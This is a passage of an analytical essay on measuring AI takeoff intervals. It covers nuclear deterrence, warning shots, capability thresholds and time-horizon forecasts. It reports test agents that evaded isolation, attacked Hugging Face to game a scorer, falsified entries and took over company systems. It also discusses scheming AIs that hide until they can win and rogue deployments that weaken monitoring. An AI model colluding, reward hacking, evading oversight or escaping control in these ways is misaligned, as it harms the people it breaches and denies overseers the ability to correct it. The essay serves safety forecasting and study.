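Kokotajlo's examples of 30-year leads mostly come from before nuclear weapons, which let a technologically backward state do enormous damage to an advanced one. North Korea is decades behind the United States in most technologies, yet an American president could not attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how the same risk restrained the superpowers, because whoever attacked could expect the other side's surviving weapons to destroy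 them in a second strike.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI could end this protection in a *Foreign Affairs* article and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They argue that if AI does undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give a state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, suggests that whether AI will provide the capabilities to undermine deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics.

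An AI-guided strike would need to be almost perfect to disarm a nuclear rival. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the strike would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. Rivals can also move their weapons, build decoys and add to their arsenals when they suspect that someone has learned to find them.

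*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the other side, arguing that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has so far limited great-power conflict. Military planners have long considered a first strike that cripples the enemy's nuclear forces, which could begin and end a war within hours. The calculation above favours the defender because it assumes independence, whereas one breakthrough could expose many weapons at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and missile defences that stop whatever survives. Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these against a major nuclear power, and AI would have to overcome physical limits on sensors and interceptors as well as analyse the data. Nuclear forces are therefore a good reason to doubt that a lead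 of a few months would be decisive, but a weaker reason to rule out a decisive lead after several years of very fast progress.

The need to build physical equipment could also delay a decisive advantage. The Germany that would have overwhelmed the world of 1910 had already built its tanks and aircraft, whereas an AI project that is 30 years ahead in ideas has not built 30 years' worth of equipment. Sytsma uses construction times of two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories and 15 months to five and a half years for data centres, so a six-month lead could run out before the leader finished a factory. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. This delay matters least for cyberattacks, persuasion and better use of existing weapons, which need little new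 equipment. AI might also shorten construction times.

The spread of technology could erase a lead before the leader can use it. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo replied that technology leaks far more from a whole economy than from one AI project. But software is easier to steal than a factory. The Soviet Union still had years of work to do after it obtained a bomb design, whereas a rival that copied a finished AI model could run it as soon as it had enough chips. The rival might take longer to learn to improve the model as skilfully as the team that made it.

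Rivals may also attack the leading project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which states that fear a rival's bid for dominance could sabotage its AI, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. As a precedent, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the precedent also shows that a state may hesitate until it is too late.

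Waiting is also risky in Sytsma's model. He tested policies that cut a leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its hardware construction, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93 percent of the relevant runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 percent of those with one. Sabotage and economic denial can delay a decisive advantage only if rivals recognise the danger early enough to act.

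### The interval so far

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the latest act that could date Trump's recognition under the middle rule. By 4 December nobody had demonstrated a decisive strategic advantage. If nobody secretly held one either, the interval from recognition to advantage is longer than 66 days, with no upper limit in the record. The minimum rises to 73 days if recognition is dated to Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September, and to more than 16 months under the loose rule, which dates it to July 2025.

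Statisticians call an observation like this right-censored. The same thing happens when a medical study ends while some of the patients are still alive. The researchers know that those patients survived for at least the length of the study, but not how much longer they will live. The 66 days is likewise a minimum, so entering it in a table of completed intervals or averaging it with them would be a mistake. The minimum also rises by one day every day, which does not mean that takeoff is slowing down.

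A forecaster can learn very little from such a short wait. Suppose that on 29 September she expected a median interval of two years, with the same chance of the advantage arriving on any given day. She would have put the chance of it arriving within 66 days at only 6 percent, so its absence over that period ruled out just that 6 percent. Because she assumed a constant daily chance, her median for the remaining wait is still two years.

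If a decisive advantage appears, its date may be known only roughly. Suppose investigators later establish that nobody had it on 1 March 2028 and that somebody had it by 1 September 2028. Counting from 29 September 2026, the interval would be between about 17 and 23 months, and a report should give that range instead of the midpoint. Under the strict rule, neither Trump nor Xi had met the start milestone in the events examined, so both milestones are still in the future. The record then gives no minimum for the interval and does not show which milestone will come first.

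If the advantage comes before leaders recognise AI's importance, the interval is negative. For example, if a company's AI gives it a decisive advantage in January 2029 and recognition comes in June, the interval is minus five months. A report should keep the minus sign and include a note that the advantage came first. Changing the figure to zero would hide how late the leaders were, and dropping the minus sign would make readers think the leaders had five months' warning.

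Forecasts should also state the chance of a negative interval separately. Suppose a model produces 100 futures, 70 with an interval of 24 months and 30 with an interval of minus six months. The average is 15 months, which matches none of the futures and hides the 30 percent chance of no warning. Leaving out the negative cases would be worse, because it would raise the average to 24 months by ignoring the most dangerous futures. In some futures, the holder of the advantage might use it to remove leaders from power before enough of them had recognised what AI could do. The start milestone would then never occur and there would be no interval to calculate, so forecasters should count these futures separately as takeovers without prior recognition.

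## From blatant power-seeking to catastrophe

An AI system that its makers no longer control could also hold a decisive advantage. The second metric in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures how much warning people would get of that danger. It is the time from when a misaligned AI "blatantly seeks power" to when an AI exists that would cause an existential catastrophe if its goals were wrong. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

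The interval starts when an AI blatantly seeks power and ends when an AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe, whether or not it does. If a company finished an AI in June 2029 that could overpower every government, the interval would end then, even if the AI had exactly the goals its makers intended and nothing bad had happened. The interval can also start with a clumsy AI from one company and end with a far more capable one from another.

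Both an AI's design and its circumstances affect what it could do. A model that could cause a catastrophe with a million copies running and full internet access might be harmless on one isolated computer. Davidson notes that even AI that multiplies intellectual output tenfold may be much less risky if it makes no plans and doesn't understand how people hold power. A forecaster should therefore state how many copies of the AI she assumes are running and what they can access.

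Davidson expects alignment work, which tries to give AI the goals its makers intend, to be particularly useful on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet cause a catastrophe. A short interval also leaves researchers little time to work with such systems.

### Dates that people confuse with the end milestone

In late 2026 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he felt "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of our future" within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee found this kind of language confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others use it to mean something like a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz quotes them both and distinguishes the point of no return from visible takeover and from physical death. He sees good reasons to care about all three dates.

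Visible takeover is when AI systems are clearly in charge. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines takeover roughly as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do today. A president who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He would still consider it terrible if everyone survived, because humans would no longer govern themselves.

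These dates could be years apart. Suppose an AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe in January 2029, people lose the ability to stop it in March, it openly takes charge in January 2030, and the first mass deaths come a year after that. Davidson's interval ends in January 2029. Measuring to visible takeover would overstate the warning time by a year, and measuring to the first mass deaths would overstate it by two. If the AI is well aligned, none of the later events would happen.

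### Planning around the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk. He argues that this is the date we care about. Precautions taken after that day can do little good, even if years pass before anyone sees an AI take over.

Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come well before an AI has armies or factories. The AI only has to neutralise the people who would stop it, because after that its position improves with time. When he wrote, those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers. If a flawed safety method had produced the AI, the AI would need to persuade officials that the method had worked, and many respected people would already be saying that it had.

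In one of his scenarios, a government and a technology company build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought to run. The AGI neutralises its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that certain restrictions and safeguards will keep it safe. It then needs time to overcome those restrictions, so people would still appear to be in charge after they could no longer change the outcome.

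The point of no return could come before Davidson's end milestone. A company that dismisses AI risk might use its latest AI tools to win the argument over safety, or AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on precautions. In either case, humanity could lose its chance to act before any AI could cause a catastrophe by itself.

The point of no return is very hard to date. Kokotajlo says it will probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence, rather than a single day. Claiming that it has passed means claiming that nothing people might still try would work, which nobody can check. Davidson's end milestone is a level of ability, which is easier to forecast, so it makes sense to calculate the interval to that milestone and state separately how much earlier the point of no return might come.

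### What makes power-seeking blatant

Davidson does not define "blatantly". A workable rule is that outsiders must be able to establish what the AI did and why, which comes down to five questions:

1. Did the AI do something that its operators had not authorised?
2. Did it gain resources or access?
3. Did the behaviour persist when a run ended or someone intervened?
4. Is there evidence of what the AI was trying to achieve?
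5. Do independent investigators agree on the answers?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, wants investigators to ask similar questions after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these include whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so the start date may stay provisional for that long.

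### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Roughly a third of the tasks were impossible by accident, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. An attack on Hugging Face's real systems began on 11 July, and around 700 of these agents joined it.

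Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, so their action was clearly unauthorised. The agents also gained access to another company's systems.

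The evidence for persistence is also strong. The agents' joint projects outlasted individual agents because new agents read the messages and continued the work. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents at OpenAI over three months, each emerging after the previous one was wiped out. The second group attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

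Intent is harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents already had a way to work out the answers to the test, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many observers at first thought that the agents were after the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gave that explanation in July, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, believed it when she began.

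Independent investigators have not agreed on the whole episode either. METR's investigation did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's systems, which is probably the part most relevant to power-seeking. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI's published account drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports are not separate confirmation.

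In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had reached real systems during testing. When a test is misconfigured, it is harder to tell whether an action was unauthorised. If an agent is instructed to attack a system that turns out to belong to a real company, it may just be following instructions. Such a case is blatant only if the agent worked out that the target was real and carried on.

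### Whether the clock has started

People who accept everything METR found can still disagree about whether the July attack was blatant power-seeking. Someone who thinks it was would measure from 11 July, when hundreds of agents knowingly broke into systems they had no permission to use. On this view, it doesn't matter that the agents did so for a better score, because power is useful for almost any goal, and an AI that seeks it as a means could be as dangerous as one that wants it for its own sake.

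The other thinks the clock hasn't started, because the agents were trying to pass a test and their behaviour was an extreme form of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task properly. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped. On this view, an AI's behaviour counts as blatant power-seeking only if it tries to gain control over people or resist correction.

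Christiano's view falls between these. According to the introduction to his lectures, he thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The two main escalations missing were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. How much those missing steps matter depends partly on how easily a more capable AI would take them.

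He has argued that humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving "GPT-10", a hypothetical, much stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this plausible but suspects that many people don't believe it. He also lists ways the incident could end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. These possibilities don't rule out a catastrophe, but they show that an AI taking over a test doesn't by itself make one inevitable.

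Under a loose rule that counts seeking power as a means to some other goal, this interval began in July 2026. Under a strict rule that also requires an attempt to overcome human control, it has not yet begun, at least on the evidence METR examined, though an investigation of the later takeover at OpenAI could change that. The loose rule allows two start dates, the attack on 11 July and METR's report on 26 August. The attack is the right date for when the AI behaved this way, but most people had no detailed account of its motives until the report 46 days later.

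### The AI that hides

The main objection to the metric is that a capable and misaligned AI would not seek power blatantly until it could win. If it made an early attempt and failed, its developers would retrain it or shut it down. An AI that understood this would behave well and wait, which researchers call scheming. Nobody would see blatant power-seeking before the catastrophe, so there would be no warning.

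The interval would be zero if the AI acted as soon as it became able to cause a catastrophe, and negative if it waited for better odds. For example, it might gain the ability in March 2028 and first act openly in October.

The usual reply is that weaker or less careful systems will reveal their power-seeking first. Davidson's metric allows for this, because different AIs can mark the start and end of the interval it measures. Having many agents also makes exposure more likely. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a plot, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 70 percent. But copies of the same model aren't independent, since whatever makes one cautious probably makes the others cautious too.

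The July attack supports this reply for the AI of 2026. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which investigators could later read. But the attack shows how a more careful group might hide. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, the agents had made false entries in small-scale attempts to fool the automated scorer. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling human investigators.

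Developers' attempts to fix the problem could also make it harder to see. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026*, a forum post, argues that future models will learn about the July attack from their training data and could avoid detection by studying how people detected and responded to it. This is plausible, although a model that reads about a failed plot doesn't necessarily acquire a reason to start one.

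How serious the objection is therefore depends on whether one thinks the start milestone has already occurred. Anyone who accepts the July attack as that milestone already has a start date, which later concealment by an AI can't change. The objection is more serious for someone who is waiting for an open attempt to overcome human control. The systems most capable of such an attempt may also be the best at concealing it, so she may never get the clearer evidence she needs.

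### Do warning shots change behaviour?

Kokotajlo uses "warning shots" to mean smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. He thinks that whether they occur matters more than how quickly the economy grows, and he includes them in his definition of a slow takeoff. A warning shot is only useful if people respond to it, and commentators disagree about how well people responded to the July attack.

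Soon after the attack, the technology newsletter Platformer argued in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. A month later, METR's findings drew a stronger reaction. Platformer reported a new debate about whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to pace the development of advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work after the incidents. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the attack caused international concern but thinks it still hasn't received the attention it deserves.

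The reaction may have had little to do with how new the behaviour was. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was unprecedented and that we should ask why this one caught people's attention. Mowshowitz made a similar point about forecasters who changed their minds after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. He thinks the companies' own statements and public trends should have persuaded them months earlier. If people need a trusted outsider to tell them what the evidence means, a warning could exist for months before anyone acts on it.

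People might also learn the wrong lesson. A government could respond to an AI-driven cyberattack by tightening its rules on hacking while doing nothing about loss of control. The pauses show that a serious incident can change what companies do for a while, but they are weaker evidence that developers will solve the underlying problem. Davidson's measure of the time to catastrophe still starts with the incident, even if it changes nothing important.

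Cotra doubts that people can count on another chance. Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, quotes the view that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She worries that AI could get better at hiding problems, and that companies could cover them up without fixing them. That would make the start milestone harder to observe even if misaligned behaviour became more common.

### Forecasts of takeover

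Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness of the agents' behaviour, which does not imply that the other half will also take six months. She forecast that, within six months of August 2026, the most advanced agents would probably be capable of establishing a "rogue deployment", a hidden operation that keeps running inside an AI company without permission.

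Such an operation could lead to takeover. In Cotra's scenario, the agents recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's security and monitoring, and gain more influence as staff hand over more work. The agents come to control the company and the development of its future AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend on these systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force. The point of no return could come while the operation was still inside the company, when staff could no longer trust the tools they would need to find it.

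Christiano's forecasts are easy to confuse because they concern several events. In the first of three lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he gave the shorter period as 6 to 18 months in the second lecture. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

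He gave no percentages for these periods, saying that any number would be subjective because no quantitative model or set of comparable events could supply one. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible, he would expect roughly a 50 percent chance that AI takes over. That estimate has no deadline, so it doesn't mean a 50 percent chance within three years.

Christiano was more precise in an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if they did not slow down. If takeover in that year requires superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that takeover happens within the year in more than 30 percent of the futures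 where superintelligence arrives. He must therefore think that takeover could happen within months of AI becoming capable of it.

Christiano came closest to Davidson's end milestone when he discussed AI that could overthrow the government. He thought it urgent to find out whether such AI was 3, 6 or 12 months away. The interval, counted from the July attack, would then be about 7, 10 or 16 months. He didn't say how likely each possibility was. An AI that could overthrow one government might also still be unable to cause an existential catastrophe.

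Scenarios are another source of intervals. 80,000 Hours summarises *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030, a gap of about three years. AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) discusses why takeover takes so long. In Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research tells a fictional story in which AI takes over in two years. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but its dates aren't evidence of how likely that sequence is.

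At the other extreme, Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker, gives "doom" no chance by 2050. He debated Shapira in November 2026 in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but he argues that no single AI will become dominant because many AIs will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre.

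The forecasts look less contradictory once each is matched to its event:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Agents able to establish a rogue deployment | Likely within six months of August 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year of November 2026, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Closer to 10 percent than 1 percent within the same year |
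| Lifland | Humanity no longer controls its future | "Very worried" about the next 3 to 12 months |
| Mowshowitz | Point of no return | Realistic but unlikely during 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | AI takeover | By 2030 in the scenario |
| Narayanan | Death of all humans | Zero chance by 2050 |

Narayanan could be right that humans will not be extinct by 2050 even if AI takes over in 2028, because takeover and extinction are different events. But the competition between AIs that he relies on would not guarantee that humans stay in control. Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another, and that misaligned AIs with different goals could share an interest in neutralising the people who want to restrain them. Competition makes it less likely that one AI will dominate the others, but it protects humans only if some of the competitors are on their side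 or remain under their control.

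## Between strategically significant capability levels

Davidson's third metric is the time between two strategically significant capabilities, and the forecaster has to choose both milestones. A level is strategically significant if reaching it changes what a state, a company or an attacker can do, or how soon the next level arrives. Most benchmark gains do neither. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but passing 70 percent gave nobody a new option. An AI that breaks into well-defended systems without supervision would give its user one, and an AI that writes all of its developer's code would make the next level arrive sooner.

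Several organizations have already defined series of strategically significant capability levels. The AI Futures Project designed its milestones for forecasting, while AI companies set thresholds to decide when their own models need stronger safeguards.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by imagining a future AI at work in the present day. This keeps the comparison fixed, because the human staff the AI must match don't become more productive as AI tools improve. The definitions date from December 2025 and replaced those in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which were written for the *AI 2027* scenario.

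| Milestone | Definition since December 2025 | Definition in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Without any human coders, gets a project's coding done as fast as its human coders would without AI, using 5 percent of the project's computing power | "Superhuman coder": the same 5 percent runs 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder |
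| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also matches the research judgement of a staff who are all as skilled as the project's top researcher, using 1 percent of its computing power | Does the best researcher's job, with the same two factors of 30 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one | Similar gap, with the same two factors of 30 |
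| TED-AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No equivalent |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Same gap, at every cognitive task |

To have a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. An Automated Coder only has to replace the company's existing programmers. It should therefore arrive earlier, so in the same future, an interval that starts there is longer than one that starts at the superhuman coder.

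TED-AI has the most concrete test. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it must be able to automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once.

The levels defined by gaps are much harder to observe. The AI Futures Project measures the gap for a superintelligent AI researcher in standard deviations. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach. Forecasters have to imagine researchers drawn from parallel Earths, because this one has too few people. They can use a model to calculate when AI will reach that level, but comparing the AI with living researchers couldn't confirm that it had.

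The wording of milestones still changes between updates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) described the Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers but no AI. That is a higher standard than the project's own top researcher, unless the project already employs the best in the world. They expect to see this level in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. A company is unlikely to test this by firing its researchers, so even this milestone, which sounds like an event, will probably be dated from surveys and estimates.

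### Developers' thresholds

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's only two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI applies the levels to three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, so the framework has no threshold for AI that could gain power by persuading people.

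Reaching one level can also affect how soon the next arrives, because safeguards use money and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

A developer judges when its own models reach a capability level, and it has an interest in the date. Declaring early brings expensive obligations but also advertises a powerful product. Outsiders may disagree with the developer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra read METR's report on AI research at Anthropic and Anthropic's safety policy, and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her judgment and a declaration by Anthropic would be separate pieces of evidence, so anyone compiling a table of milestones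 should state which one they used.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The interval is 208 days, or nearly seven months.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access but no human direction, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. The Indian Express reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing. On a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent with its production safeguards off, while Sol, which had not crossed the Critical threshold, scored 78.5 percent. This looks like a change in what an attacker could do.

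The interval's two dates rest on different standards of proof. In February, OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It made the matching statement about Astra on 7 August, saying that it could not rule out Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The interval between the two precautions is 183 days. The interval between confirmed findings would be shorter than 208 days if OpenAI's first model to definitely reach High came after February.

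Both models also existed inside OpenAI before it announced anything about them. If GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High 30 days before its launch and Astra had reached Critical 60 days before its designation, the interval between the capabilities would be 178 days. Equal delays would cancel out, but OpenAI has more reason to test a model thoroughly when it might be Critical, so Astra's delay could easily be longer.

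The figure doesn't hold in other fields. OpenAI says it took the same approach to biology in 2025, when its models began to show advanced capabilities there. According to the company's safety assessment, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its newest models were still only High in biology and chemistry in November 2026. Even counting from the last day of 2025, more than ten months had passed without the models reaching Critical in biology.

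In the same assessment, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company to do so. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model in one test and cut the time it took by an average of 43 percent, against 15 percent for Sol. That kind of ability could speed up progress to the next level, Critical. Because an internal model may have reached High earlier, 17 November is only the latest possible start date for the interval from High to Critical in self-improvement, which has no end date.

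### Rules for dating a level

Whether to date a capability level by the first internal model or the first release depends on who could use the capability. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) dates the superhuman coder to when the leading company develops it internally, which makes sense for an AI that speeds up its own developer's research. For an attack by an outsider, the relevant date is when the outsider gets access. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 210 days after it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, but the widely available version refuses tasks such as writing proof-of-concept attacks. Most would-be attackers therefore did not have access to this level of capability when OpenAI did.

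Leaving out internal models can also distort a trend. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic made a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding newer internal models weakens that view and raises the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. If the date a model reached a level internally is unknown, its announcement date can be used as the latest possible date.

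A forecaster must also decide whether the interval describes one laboratory or the frontier, meaning the most advanced models anywhere. The 208 days describe only OpenAI. A rival's model might have met the definition of Critical in July, and OpenAI would have had no reason to announce it. An interval for the frontier uses the earliest date any company reached each milestone, so it can start with one laboratory and end with another. Starting when the first company reaches High and ending when a slower company reaches Critical would make progress look slower than it was.

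The definitions of capability levels can change between milestones. On 18 August, between the two cyber dates, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The post that designated Astra still linked to the 2025 update, so both ends of the 208-day interval appear to use the same definitions. If a later framework lowers the threshold for Critical, a forecaster should apply the old definition to new models or retest the old models under the new one.

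Retesting isn't always possible. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. If nobody can remeasure the starting milestone, reporting two shorter intervals, one under each definition, is better than joining them into one.

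### Time horizons between the levels

A continuous measure can track how far AI has come between named levels, which the levels themselves cannot show. The best known is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time humans need. If the curve crosses 50 percent at two hours, the agent has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

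A model's time horizon doesn't cleanly separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

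By then METR was running out of tasks that models failed, and without such tasks it can't tell how long a task a model could complete. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Any measurement above that level is better treated as "at least 16 hours" than as a point on a trend.

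On 20 November, METR raised the ceiling on its measurements with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks, but that METR estimated how long people would take on them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

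### A date for month-long tasks

A time horizon can turn a level such as "AI that does month-long tasks" into a date. If the current horizon is *h*, the target is *L* and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

This estimate counts a working week as 40 hours and a working month as 160. If Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours when its release began on 3 September 2026, a horizon of one working month is two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 7.2 months, until April 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until November 2027.

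The required success rate matters more than the doubling time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The difference is about 3.4 doublings. If Astra has the same ratio between its two horizons, the dates are:

| Required success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
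|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80 percent | April 2028 | Late 2029 |

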